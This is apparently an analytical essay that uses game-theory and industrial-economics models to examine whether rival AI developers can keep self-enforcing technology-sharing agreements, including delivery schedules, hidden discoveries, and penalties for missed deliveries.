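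In some cases, only money can keep the laggard from racing. In the worked example, where a discovery pays 0.9, a hopeless laggard would gain about 2.2 per period from racing, after paying for its research and accidents. Its racing would cost the leader about 3.7 per period, mostly because the leader would no longer have its discoveries to itself. Both are therefore better off if the leader pays the laggard 3 per period not to race. The leader has no reason to stop paying, because this laggard would race however far behind it was.

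Technology sharing fails at the same gap, even though the leader would give up about 3 per period on average. The leader has to give up 8.55 at once each time it makes a discovery, and that is more than the rest of the deal is worth to it. It would never gain that much by withholding a payment of 3.

Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard use the technology without learning how it works, for example through an online service. This would probably work more like giving the laggard money than like sharing the technology. The laggard would benefit from the leader's progress but would fall further behind in its ability to race, so the leader might eventually cut off the laggard's access.

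Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?* argues that concessions can persuade a state not to build a bomb if its threat to build one is credible. A state can expect no concessions if the programme would be too costly or if it fears a preventive war.

### Licensing research when a court enforces the deal

*Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models two firms, each working through a project of equally difficult steps. A firm can sell its product only after it completes all of them. Each firm can see the other's progress. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to license a step to the other for a fee, and courts enforce the licence.

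Since the fee can compensate either side, the firms share whenever this raises their joint profit. Let M be the profit per unit of time of a firm that has the market to itself, D the profit of each firm when both are selling, and c the cost of research. Suppose that the project has two steps, and that the leader has finished while the laggard has one step left. If they share, they earn 2D together. If they don't, the leader earns M while the laggard spends c. So they share if

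2D > M − c.

Now suppose that the leader has finished one step and the laggard none. If the condition above holds, the firms know that they will share the second step anyway. The leader has no future monopoly to protect, so they share the first step too. If the condition fails, they share the first step only if

β(M + c) + (1 − β)(2D − M + c) > 0.

The first term is the gain if the laggard then overtakes the leader and brings the product to market sooner. The second is the loss if the leader finishes first but has a shorter monopoly. The weight β equals (h + r)²/(2h + r)², where h is the rate at which a firm completes steps and r is the interest rate.

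With h = 0.5, r = 0.2 and c = 0.5, from one of Erkal and Minehart's examples, and D = 1, β is about 0.34. The firms share both steps if M is below 2.5, only the first if it is between 2.5 and about 5.7, and neither if it is higher. They are therefore less willing to share as the project nears completion, because a one-step lead is worth more near the end, when it almost guarantees finishing first, than early on, when the laggard can still overtake. The published version, *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (Erkal and Minehart, 2014), explains the pattern as a trade-off between protecting the leader from rivalry, avoiding duplicated research and getting to market quickly.

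The pattern can reverse if competition is so intense that a laggard might quit. With the same research costs, but with D at 0.4 and M at 1.2, the firms would share the last step, since 0.8 is more than 0.7. But if the leader starts one step ahead, the firms' joint profit is worth about 2.7 if it withholds the first step and 2.5 if it shares. By withholding, the leader may get two steps ahead, and the laggard then drops out and leaves it the whole market. If the laggard instead completes the first step on its own, the firms are level again, and whichever finishes next shares the second step. Erkal and Minehart also find that sharing may start late if the laggard is much worse at the second step than at the first, because an early licence would make it begin the expensive second-step research sooner.

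In Stafford and Trager's model, every frontier discovery has the same chance of being TAI, so neither side ever learns that it is close. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% in the worked example gives a rough idea of how signs that TAI is near would affect the bargain. The laggard then races at a gap of two, because it can expect fewer deliveries before it loses, and only a gap of three supports a deal. So two developers could sign at a gap of two, and the laggard could want to leave once they see signs that TAI is near. In the licensing model, sharing usually ends because the leader wants a monopoly. In either case, an agreement that works years before the breakthrough may not last until it arrives.

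### More than two developers

A leader with several rivals would need a deal with each of them, and some may be much further behind than others. In the worked example, the leader would share with a single rival that was two discoveries behind but not with one that was four behind. If it leaves the more distant rival out, that rival keeps racing, and the leader no longer gets the guaranteed victory that made the deal attractive.

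Racing may also become more intense. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research. This rises to 50% with three labs and 95%, the most the model allows, with four or five. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Labs race harder because each additional lab is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it causes.

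These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of actual risk. Gan assumes the 50% and 75% figures for three labs and fits the model to them. The first result also depends on assuming that, at a given research share, adding labs doesn't change the total danger. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

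Gan's model also suggests a very different kind of sharing, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would slow down to the pace the labs would choose together, without anyone having to promise to stop research. This doesn't work in Stafford and Trager's model, where one of two developers that start a period level can still pull ahead with a single discovery, and that discovery may be TAI. Full publication removes the race only if nobody can keep the last step private. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete.

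### Knowledge that doesn't come in units

In the worked example, a deal works only when the gap between the developers is one exact size. If they disagree by a single discovery about how far apart they are, one of them will think the deal is not worth keeping. Real technology has no agreed unit of progress, so disagreements of this size seem very likely.

Some of this precision comes from counting in whole discoveries. When the penalty for losing is 2.5 per period, for example, the same formulas suggest that both sides would cooperate at gaps between about 1.1 and 1.6, but no whole number falls in that range. Stafford and Trager make a similar point about very small gaps: their model sometimes allows a deal at a gap of one, but if knowledge were continuous, there might always be some gaps near zero at which the laggard would refuse. Their general finding that a laggard can be too close or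 too far behind for a deal is therefore more credible than any particular number.

### Sabotage

In the model, a laggard's only threat is to do research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would go further and disable a rival's AI project before it gave the rival a decisive advantage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

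A threat of sabotage could help sustain a sharing agreement, because the threat doesn't weaken as the gap grows. In the worked example, a leader gains at most about 2.2 in present value by withholding a discovery, however far ahead it is. If breaking the deal also exposed the leader to sabotage with a larger expected loss than that, it would share at any gap. But the leader could use sabotage too, and might prefer attacking the laggard's laboratories to paying the laggard to close them.

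The threat may also not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. States could then threaten each other only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

Research on nuclear deals suggests that the threat of force could change which gaps in progress allow a deal. Bas and Coe model deals to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons when the alternative may be war. They predict that deals come either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. They find support for this in the historical record. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the Goldilocks effect. In their theory, the threat of immediate conflict can enforce a deal with a state that is close to success, whereas the leader in Stafford and Trager's model can only threaten to race, and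 a close laggard is happy to race.

### Safety effort

Developers in the baseline model choose whether to do research but not how carefully to do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people make the second choice. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them by 1 step, and an unsafe one, which advanced them by 1.5 and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

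Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 338 people and its statistical significance depends on which other variables the analysis includes.

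If laggards do cut corners, a race would be more dangerous than in the baseline model, and the leader would have a stronger reason to prevent it. In the worked example, the leader would share at any gap if it lost 0.45 per period, instead of 0.25, to the laggard's accidents.

The same logic implies that safer research could make a deal harder to sustain, because a race would be less frightening. Gan finds a similar effect among racing labs, which raise their capability research from 50% to 75% when each has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would be about 4% if the labs also coordinated their pace.

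### Shared knowledge that helps the laggard catch up

Every discovery the leader shares brings the laggard closer to TAI. Stafford and Trager regard this as a strength of the deal, because it preserves the threat that deters the leader from reneging. Sharing is safe for the leader only if each discovery closes exactly one step of the gap and doesn't speed up the laggard's own research. If an older discovery contained enough hints for the laggard to work out the next one, a gap of two steps would become a gap of one, and the laggard would start to race.

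The time needed to close a gap can also change while the gap stays the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both sides pause but computing power keeps growing, so a laggard that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. After two years, it would need less than six months to reach the leader's frozen position, down from 12 months at the start.

The opposite problem is that a laggard may lose the ability to race. Stafford and Trager assume that the laggard can return to research at full speed after any number of years. In practice, its best researchers may have moved abroad or changed fields, and a leader that noticed this would have less reason to keep sharing.

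## When the leader's discoveries are hidden

In the deals described so far, the laggard sees every discovery the leader makes. But real laboratories keep much of their progress secret. In March 2026, outsiders learned of Anthropic's strongest model because a misconfigured publishing system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic then confirmed that it was already testing the model with selected customers. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed an Axios report that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones.

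If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, it can't enforce a deal in which the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes. The leader could make five discoveries, admit to two and share only two older ones.

### One delivery every K periods

Stafford and Trager therefore have the leader hand over one discovery every K periods, however many it has made in the meantime. If the leader ever fails to deliver on time, or if the laggard does any research, the grim trigger ends the deal. The laggard only has to check whether a discovery arrived on the due date.

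The drawback is that the leader owes a discovery even when it has found nothing. Suppose the gap is two and K is three. If the leader makes no discoveries for nine periods, it hands over one of its two spare discoveries after the third period and the other after the sixth. The laggard has then caught up without doing any research. After the ninth period the leader owes another discovery but has none left that the laggard lacks. The deal ends and the two race from the same position, so the leader, which was certain to reach TAI first under the deal, now has an even chance.

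If the leader misses a delivery, the laggard has to end the deal even if it is sure the leader is honest, because excusing bad luck would remove the threat that keeps the leader delivering. The laggard could use a gentler penalty instead, but a missed delivery must still leave the leader worse off.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal of this kind can still be self-enforcing when the chance of a discovery and the payoff from an ordinary discovery are both in a middle range, and the chance that any one discovery is TAI is low enough. They regard this as a strong test of the idea, because the laggard in this version cannot observe the leader's discoveries at all.

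The result is numerical. The public draft lacks the online appendix that describes the method, and it gives no figures for the middle ranges or for the schedules that worked. But the model's rules are clear enough to work out some examples.

### The chance that an honest leader runs out

The following calculation gives the probability that bad luck alone ends the deal. It uses Stafford and Trager's rules but is not in their paper.

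Call the K periods between two deliveries a block. Let q be the chance that the gap ever falls to one below its level at the start of a block, before the leader reaches TAI. It depends on what the leader finds during the block:

- If it finds nothing, the delivery lowers the gap by one immediately.
- If it makes one discovery, the delivery returns the gap to where it started, and the chance of a later fall is q again.
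- If it makes two, the gap ends the block one higher and has to fall by two, which has a chance of q × q.
- If it reaches TAI, the race is over and the gap never falls.

Each discovery that isn't TAI therefore multiplies the chance by q. A single period contributes 1 − v for finding nothing and v(1 − t)q for an ordinary discovery, where v is the chance of a discovery and t the chance that a discovery is TAI. Since luck in one period doesn't affect luck in the next, the K periods multiply together:

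q = (1 − v + v(1 − t)q)^K.

This equation can have several solutions, and q is the smallest. A leader that starts with a gap of G misses a delivery once it has used up all G spare discoveries and owes one more. The gap has to fall G + 1 times, so the chance of an innocent collapse is q to the power G + 1.

The table uses the values from the earlier examples, v = 0.4 and t = 0.1. The last column shows Kv − 1, the average number of discoveries the leader makes in a full block minus the one it hands over.

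| Periods between deliveries (K) | q | Innocent collapse from a gap of 2 | Innocent collapse from a gap of 4 | Average change in the gap per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 45% | 27% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 8% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1% | under 0.1% | +0.6 |

One extra period between deliveries makes a large difference. A leader that delivers every two periods gives away discoveries faster than it makes them, so it will eventually run out unless TAI arrives first. If it delivers every three periods instead, it gains slightly on average, but too few discoveries early on can still use up a gap of two.

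A schedule of one delivery every 2.5 periods would keep the gap steady on average, but the gap would still move up and down at random, as it does in an open race. Only the leader's luck would matter, though, because the laggard would advance on a fixed timetable.

### Which schedules both sides would keep

An honest leader's ability to meet a schedule matters only if both sides want to keep to it. In the worked example, where a discovery yields 0.9 per period, few schedules meet this condition. The next table compares the deal with an open race for each side. It also follows from the model's rules and is not in the paper.

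| Periods between deliveries | Discoveries delivered per period | Gaps at which the leader delivers | Gaps at which the laggard stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 1 or more |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 or more | 4 or more |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 or more | none |

A laggard that did its own research would make 0.4 discoveries per period. If the leader delivers every two periods, it gives away more than that, so it would rather keep its discoveries and race. If it delivers every four periods, the laggard receives too little and prefers to pay for its own research.

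A delivery every three periods falls between these extremes. If the laggard is too far behind to have any hope of winning, both sides prefer the deal. Keeping the deal costs the leader 35.4 in present value, counting the discovery it is about to hand over and all later ones. A race would cost the leader 39.6, because the laggard would find the leader's older discoveries for itself and cause accidents along the way. The deliveries are worth 28.3 to the laggard, compared with 24.7 for its own research after costs.

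At smaller gaps the laggard also has some chance of winning the race, and it accepts this schedule only if it starts at least four discoveries behind. If it does, it still prefers the deal later, when it can only estimate the gap.

When the laggard can see the leader's discoveries and receives one for each new one, the same payoffs support a deal only at a gap of exactly two. The schedule makes larger gaps workable because the leader gives away slightly less and owes nothing for three periods after each delivery, not because discoveries are hidden. Two developers that could see everything could adopt the same schedule and also excuse a leader that had nothing to give.

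The example also suggests why Stafford and Trager find that the payoff from ordinary discoveries has to be in a middle range. With a distant laggard and a delivery every three periods, the deal works if a discovery's payoff is between about 0.33 and 1.2 per period. Above 1.2, the laggard finds the deliveries too slow. With a delivery every four periods, that upper limit falls to about 0.7.

Below 0.33, a distant laggard would give up research even without a deal, which makes a slow schedule dangerous. A slow schedule protects an honest leader from running out of discoveries to share, but it also lets the gap grow, by 0.6 discoveries per block when K is four. Once the gap is wide enough, the leader can stop delivering without starting a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave earlier, much as it would if the leader paid it in money.

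The chance of a discovery can be too low or too high, for similar reasons. In the worked example, a distant laggard would give up anyway if the chance were below about 15% per period. If the chance is 90%, the leader refuses to give a distant laggard one discovery every period, and the laggard refuses to wait two periods for each. This is partly because the example counts in whole periods, and a delivery every period and a half might suit both.

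A sharing schedule can work only if each discovery is unlikely to be TAI, because the laggard needs time to receive the deliveries. If each discovery has a 20% chance of being TAI, a distant laggard still accepts a delivery every three periods. At 30%, the race is too likely to end before the next delivery, so the laggard prefers its own research, which may yield a discovery in the next period. No schedule works at that point because the leader won't deliver more often.

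All of these limits apply to a laggard that is far behind. Stafford and Trager's computation also covers other gaps, where other effects may matter.

### What the laggard can infer from a missed delivery

So far the laggard has ended the deal after any miss. A real government would first ask how likely it was that the leader had cheated. Suppose the laggard thinks beforehand that there is a chance s that the leader will withhold a delivery it could make, and that an honest leader would miss this delivery with probability m. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives its suspicion after a miss:

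s / (s + (1 − s)m).

Suppose s is 5%. If the two sides are level at the start of a three-period block, an honest leader misses the next delivery with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Out of 1,000 leaders in this position, 50 withhold and about 205 of the 950 honest ones have nothing to share. A miss therefore raises the laggard's estimate of the probability that the leader is withholding from 5% to about 20%, so the leader is probably honest, but the laggard can't be confident of it.

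Now suppose an honest leader would miss with a probability of only 0.02, roughly the chance that it makes no discoveries in eight periods. Only 19 of the 950 honest leaders miss, and the laggard's suspicion rises to about 72%. With a prior suspicion of 5%, a miss raises the probability of cheating above 50% only if an honest leader would miss less than about 5% of the time.

So slower schedules reduce innocent collapses and also make the remaining misses better evidence of cheating. But the laggard has to wait longer for that evidence, and a leader that plans to cheat can use the time to extend its lead.

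A gap that both sides know about at the start has a similar effect. If the leader begins with two discoveries the laggard lacks, it can always make the first two deliveries, even if it finds nothing new. A miss on either date therefore proves that it is withholding. By the third delivery, a miss no longer proves this, because the laggard doesn't know how many spare discoveries the leader has. After a lucky run the leader might have ten, and so no excuse for a miss, but the laggard can't see that.

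A laggard that stops receiving deliveries also doesn't know where it stands in the race. The two are level if the leader is honest, but if the leader is cheating, the laggard is behind, perhaps by more than when the deal began. In the worked example, a race is worth 12.9 to the laggard if it is level and −4.7 if it is two discoveries behind. It would race in both cases, but if ordinary discoveries were worth less, it might do better to stay out when far behind, while still wanting to race when level.

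### Why a leader would conceal a discovery

To make a miss look innocent, the leader has to hide every discovery it could have delivered. Stafford and Trager think it can often do this only if it doesn't turn the discoveries into products. In the worked example, suppose the two sides are level and the leader makes one discovery. The leader earns 0.45 per period from the discovery if it shares it, but nothing if it hides it without using it. The discovery brings the leader closer to TAI whether it is hidden or shared, and the laggard has already agreed to leave TAI to the leader.

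The argument is weaker if a developer can profit from a discovery in private, for example by using an unreleased model in its own research. Even then, the results may reveal the discovery. Business Today reported that an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who read about the proof could tell that Anthropic had a very capable model it was not selling. A laboratory that used such a model only to improve its next one would leave less evidence for outsiders to find.

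*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) describes a different motive. In its model, two firms race to finish a product. Each can work with an old method or first look for a new one that would make the remaining work much faster. A firm that finds the new method can patent it and license it to its rival for a fee, or keep it secret.

If the leader discloses that it has the faster method, its rival may stop looking for that method and hurry to finish with the old one. This improves the rival's prospects without a licence, so it will pay less for one. If the leader stays silent, the rival may waste time looking for something the leader already has.

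Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize for winning is large and a rival that independently finds the same method is likely to keep the right to use it. As an example using their formulas, suppose the product takes five years on average with the old method and one year with the new one, which takes two and a half years to find. If the rival always keeps the right to use the method, firms stop disclosing promptly once the prize exceeds 29 times a firm's annual costs. If the rival keeps that right no more than three-quarters of the time, firms disclose however large the prize is.

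Rival states have even less reason to disclose, because patent offices cannot stop a foreign government from using what its own scientists discover, and courts will not make it pay a licence fee.

Kim and Poggi's result is compatible with the finding that a leader is more willing to share when losing the race to TAI would be very harmful to it, because the recipient behaves differently in the two cases. In Kim and Poggi's race, a firm that buys a licence keeps racing with a better method, whereas in a technology-sharing agreement the laggard stops. High stakes therefore encourage a leader to hide its discoveries from a rival that is still racing, and to share them with one that has credibly stopped. A leader that doubts whether the laggard has stopped still has a reason to hide its discoveries, even if the two have signed an agreement.

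Secrecy also changes how long developers wait before they reveal anything. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose innovations improve in random jumps. Each firm sees its own jumps, but all it knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't patented yet. The first to patent ends the race and gets the larger reward.

In equilibrium, a firm patents once its innovation reaches a minimum value, which falls over time. Early on, the firm can assume that its rival has made little progress, so it waits for further improvements. As the race goes on, it increasingly fears that the rival is about to patent, so it settles for a less valuable innovation. If the firms could see each other's progress, they would disclose sooner on average, because each would hurry when it saw the other getting close, which would make the other hurry too.

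Larger rewards don't always speed up disclosure in this model either. If a firm captures more of the value of its innovation, it gains more both from patenting now and from waiting for the next improvement. When research is expensive compared with turning an innovation into a product, the gain from waiting grows faster, and firms patent later.

Fear that a rival will patent first can also cause firms to patent, and so reveal, their discoveries too early. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) fit a model of repeated patent races to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. They estimate that the best research time for society would have been 43% longer than the time firms took in the model.

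A technology-sharing agreement removes this fear, because the laggard has given up research. The leader can withhold a discovery indefinitely without the risk that the laggard will claim it. The agreement is meant to make the leader share its knowledge, but it also removes one of the pressures to disclose it, and the delivery schedule has to replace that pressure.

Concealment may do more damage than Stafford and Trager's model allows for. They assume that a laggard that goes back to research makes discoveries as often as the leader, even if the leader has been withholding knowledge. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) argues that secrecy gives the holder of the best solution a further advantage, because the holder can improve that solution in small steps while its rivals have to make a larger and rarer leap past a frontier they can't see. Frontier AI is one of the paper's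 examples. If this is right, a leader that withholds discoveries widens the gap and also slows the laggard's later attempts to close it.

Hiding a discovery doesn't always harm the other side. In *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, Curello (2021) studies partners who share a technology and divide their effort between using it and doing research to improve it. A better technology is more rewarding to use, so each improvement draws effort away from research. A small improvement can reduce research so much that every partner ends up worse off, including the one who made it. That partner would rather discard the improvement, and the others can't tell whether it has discarded one or found nothing.

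Curello finds that the partners can do better as a group when each may discard its own discoveries than when each must disclose everything. This matters little to a laggard that does no research and only wants deliveries. It could matter if the leader were a group of allied laboratories that pooled their results, because a rule that forced them to share every small advance might slow them all down.

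A developer may lose by being able to hide its progress, because its rival will expect it to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster, the effect depends on the size of that risk. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain mutual restraint when there is any delay in seeing each other's internal progress. If it is moderate, they can sustain restraint only when the delay is short enough, and if it is high, they can sustain it however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. An honest leader in a sharing agreement would also benefit from this commitment, since it could prove that it had nothing to deliver.

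### Deadlines for disclosure

A delivery schedule resembles a solution economists have found to a related problem. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) considers an agent who privately learns of a breakthrough and would rather not reveal it to a principal who wants to know immediately. In the simplest case, the principal should treat the agent generously until a deadline and poorly afterwards, unless the agent discloses a breakthrough.

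The paper's main application is unemployment insurance. The breakthrough is a job offer, which the state can't see until the worker accepts it. Germany and France pay a generous benefit up to a deadline and a low one after that. A worker who never had an offer loses the generous benefit on the same day as one who turned down several. Similarly, a leader that has discovered nothing when a delivery is due is treated the same as one that is hiding a discovery.

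Two of Curello and Sinander's assumptions don't hold for rival AI developers. The first is that the principal can commit to its policy in advance. A state can write its benefit rules into law, but a laggard can only promise to race after a miss, and the leader will believe this only if racing would then be in the laggard's interest. The second is that the agent can't use the breakthrough without the principal's knowledge. Tax records show when someone has started a job, but a laboratory can run a new model on its own computers for months before anyone outside finds out.

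## How to respond to a missed delivery that may be innocent

A laggard has options between ending the deal after every missed delivery and excusing every miss. Economists first worked them out by studying price-fixing cartels, whose members also can't take each other to court.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit output so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so a low price could mean that a rival has cheated or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to limiting output.

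In equilibrium, no firm cheats. The firms understand each other's incentives, so they know that a low price must be due to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because each of them would overproduce if low prices were excused. A laggard whose threat works is in the same position. The leader never withholds, so every miss the laggard punishes is innocent.

Green and Porter think the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s behaved roughly like this. If a price war starts in 2.5% of normal weeks and lasts ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, the firms would spend about a fifth of their time in price wars even though none of them ever cheated.

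### How long a suspension should last

The same logic suggests suspending a technology-sharing agreement after a missed delivery instead of ending it. The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Green and Porter's paper.

Suppose the leader owes one delivery per block. A block under the deal is worth 1 to the leader, and a block of racing is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.95 per block. An honest leader misses 5% of its deliveries, and a leader that has a discovery to deliver gains 2 by withholding it. After any miss, both sides race for T blocks and then resume the deal.

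Let V be the value of the deal to the leader at the start of a block. The leader gets 1 in this block. There is a 95% chance that it delivers, in which case the deal is worth V again in the next block. There is a 5% chance of a miss, which delays V by another T blocks. So

V = 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × V + 0.05 × 0.95^(T+1) × V,

which gives

V = 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.95^(T+1)).

Withholding a delivery also delays V by T blocks, which costs the leader 0.95(1 − 0.95^T)V. The threat deters the leader if this cost is at least 2.

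| Length of suspension | Value of the deal (V) | Cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 blocks | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 blocks | 17.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 blocks | 14.5 | 5.5 |
| Forever (grim trigger) | 10.3 | 9.7 |

A suspension must last at least three blocks to deter the leader from reneging. With a three-block suspension, the deal is worth 17.6, compared with 20 if honest leaders never missed a delivery. The grim trigger also deters the leader, but it destroys almost half of the deal's value.

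A three-block suspension is slightly more than necessary. If the two sides held a public lottery after each miss and suspended the deal with 82% probability, the threat would still be just enough to deter withholding, and the deal would be worth 18. No penalty that deters withholding can leave the leader better off than this, because the leader must lose at least 2 each time it is applied. An honest leader suffers the penalty in one block out of 20, so it loses at least 0.1 per block on average.

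More frequent innocent misses make the deal worth less, so the suspension has to be longer. If an honest leader misses 20% of its deliveries, the laggard has to suspend sharing for four blocks, and the deal is worth only 11.7. That miss rate is close to the rate of about 22% for a leader with nothing in reserve on the three-period schedule from the earlier examples. If an honest leader misses more than about 45% of the time, even the grim trigger fails, because a deal that breaks down so often is worth too little for the threat of losing it to deter reneging.

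The laggard can also reduce the leader's temptation to renege by asking for less. Green and Porter note that the best cartel agreement may not aim for the full monopoly profit, because looser limits on output allow fewer and shorter price wars. In a sharing agreement, this would mean a slower delivery schedule than an honest leader could meet on average.

Once a delivery has been missed, both sides would rather skip the suspension. With a three-block suspension, the deal is worth 17.6 if it resumes immediately and 15.1 if it resumes three blocks later. If the leader expects to talk the laggard out of the suspension, the threat no longer deters the leader.

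A fine would avoid this problem because the laggard would receive the money and have no reason to waive it. In the example, the leader could pay slightly more than 2 after each miss and face a suspension only if it refused to pay. Innocent misses would no longer waste anything, since the fine would only move money from one side to the other. But a laggard that profits from misses has a reason to claim that a useful delivery was worthless, and the value of real technology is easy to dispute.

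### Why a suspended deal may not restart

After a price war, the firms in a cartel can return to where they were, but two AI developers may not be able to do the same after racing for a while.

In Stafford and Trager's worked case, the leader has a 4% chance per period of reaching TAI. If a block lasts three periods, a three-block suspension lasts nine. The chance that TAI arrives in that time is 31%, even if the laggard never draws level. The gap also drifts while both sides do research. Leaving aside the chance that TAI arrives first, there is only about a 19% chance that the gap after nine periods is the same as at the start. If it has changed, the old terms may no longer suit both sides.

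A missed delivery also changes the incentives of a laggard that trusts the leader, because it shows that the two are level. In the worked case with a delivery every three periods, staying in the deal is then worth about −9 to the laggard and racing is worth about 13, so the laggard would want to race even if the agreement required it to forgive the miss.

In this case the leader can't rely on a mild penalty. It has to avoid running out of discoveries, either by starting with a larger gap or by delivering less often. Milder penalties are more useful when the laggard has less to gain from a race between equals.

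### Good news and bad news

The cost of innocent misses depends on how well a miss distinguishes cheating from bad luck. Let p be the chance that an honest leader triggers the penalty in a block and q the chance that a cheating one does. Let g be the leader's expected gain per block from planning to withhold whatever it finds. To deter this, the penalty has to cost at least g/(q − p). An honest leader suffers it with probability p, so it loses at least

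pg/(q − p) = g/(q/p − 1)

per block. What matters is therefore the ratio q/p, meaning how many times likelier the signal is if the leader is cheating.

Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each quarter and nothing in reserve. A leader that withholds everything always misses its delivery. If the laggard judges each quarter separately, an honest leader misses 60% of the time and loses 1.5 times as much to penalties as it could gain by cheating. If the laggard judges nine months at a time, the loss falls to 28% of the gain, and with two years, to under 2%. If the laggard judged every day, the loss would be nearly 180 times the gain, because almost every day passes without a discovery even in an honest laboratory.

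A delivery is a good-news signal because it suggests that the leader is honest, but a single day without one is very weak evidence of cheating. An accident at a laggard that has promised to do no research is a bad-news signal. Such accidents are rare, but when one happens it is strong evidence of cheating, however often the leader checks.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares how greater patience, faster reactions and faster reports affect cooperation. If partners can see each other's actions, all three help in the same way. If they see only imperfect signals, more patience still helps, but when partners are already very patient, faster reactions and faster reports make cooperation harder.

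The earlier point that a detection lag encourages cheating applies when a developer is certain to discover its partner's breach eventually, in which case it is better to discover it sooner. But if the developer only ever gets ambiguous evidence, it can do better by letting the evidence accumulate before it reacts. Frequent reports also let a cheating partner adjust its behaviour to how suspicious it already looks.

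The two ways of reneging call for different penalties. If the leader misses a delivery, the laggard should respond mildly, because honest leaders will sometimes miss too. If the laggard has an accident that only forbidden research could cause, the leader can respond as harshly as it likes, because an honest laggard will never trigger the penalty. Curello notes that repeated partnerships can achieve almost full cooperation when bad news proves that a partner reneged, but may achieve none when there is only good news to go on and every penalty falls on both partners.

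The penalty for an accident has to be harsh because accidents are rare. Suppose the deal is worth 1 per period to the laggard, the discount factor is 0.95, and secret research has a 5% chance per period of causing a visible accident. Ending the deal permanently then deters secret research that gains the laggard up to 0.95 per period. Suspending it for three periods deters only research that gains less than about 0.14 per period.

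This assumes that the laggard can't hide an accident or blame it on something else. If the agreement allows some research in neighbouring fields, honest laggards will have accidents too. With a 1% chance of an innocent accident per period, a permanent penalty would reduce the value of the deal from 20 to 16.8.

The laggard may also get direct evidence that the leader withheld a discovery. For example, the leader might release a product that relies on a discovery it should have handed over a year earlier. A missed delivery is not direct evidence of withholding, so an agreement could impose a short suspension for a miss and a much harsher penalty if it later turns out that the leader had something to deliver. The harsher penalty would also discourage a leader from hiding a discovery it hoped to use.

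### Judging many deliveries at once

Since luck averages out over time, the laggard could set a target for a longer period and ignore individual misses. In 1985, the economist Roy Radner showed that this approach can work for an employer who can't see how hard an employee works. If both are patient enough, they can do almost as well as if the employer could see the employee's effort.

The next table applies this idea to a leader with a 40% chance of a discovery per period. The target is the highest that an honest leader would miss at most 5% of the time. The last column uses the 10% chance that any one discovery is TAI.

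| Length of review | Expected discoveries | Target | Share a cheat could keep | Chance that TAI arrives before the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 4 | 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 25 periods | 10 | 6 | 40% | 64% |
| 50 periods | 20 | 14 | 30% | 87% |
| 100 periods | 40 | 32 | 20% | 98% |

A dishonest leader can withhold less under a longer review. In a 10-period review, the target has to be so low that a leader can withhold half its discoveries and usually still pass. In a 100-period review, it can withhold only a fifth.

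The race will probably end before the review does, since a 25-period review has only a 36% chance of being completed. Discounting also means that, at the start of the review, the penalty at the end counts for only 28% of its full weight. Radner's result needs a relationship that is long compared with the review, which two developers racing to TAI may not have.

Reviews also create bad incentives. A leader that has already met its target, or has been so unlucky that it can't, has no reason to hand over anything more before the review ends. The laggard can reduce both problems by carrying surpluses and shortfalls over to the next review as credits and debts.

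### Letting the leader owe a delivery

Economists have modelled debts of this kind as exchanges of favours. *Trading favors* (Hopenhayn and Hauser, 2004) credits the economist Markus Möbius with the original version. In his model, each of two partners privately receives, at random times, something that is worth more to the other. Both do best if they always pass it on, but a partner that passes nothing on may have received nothing.

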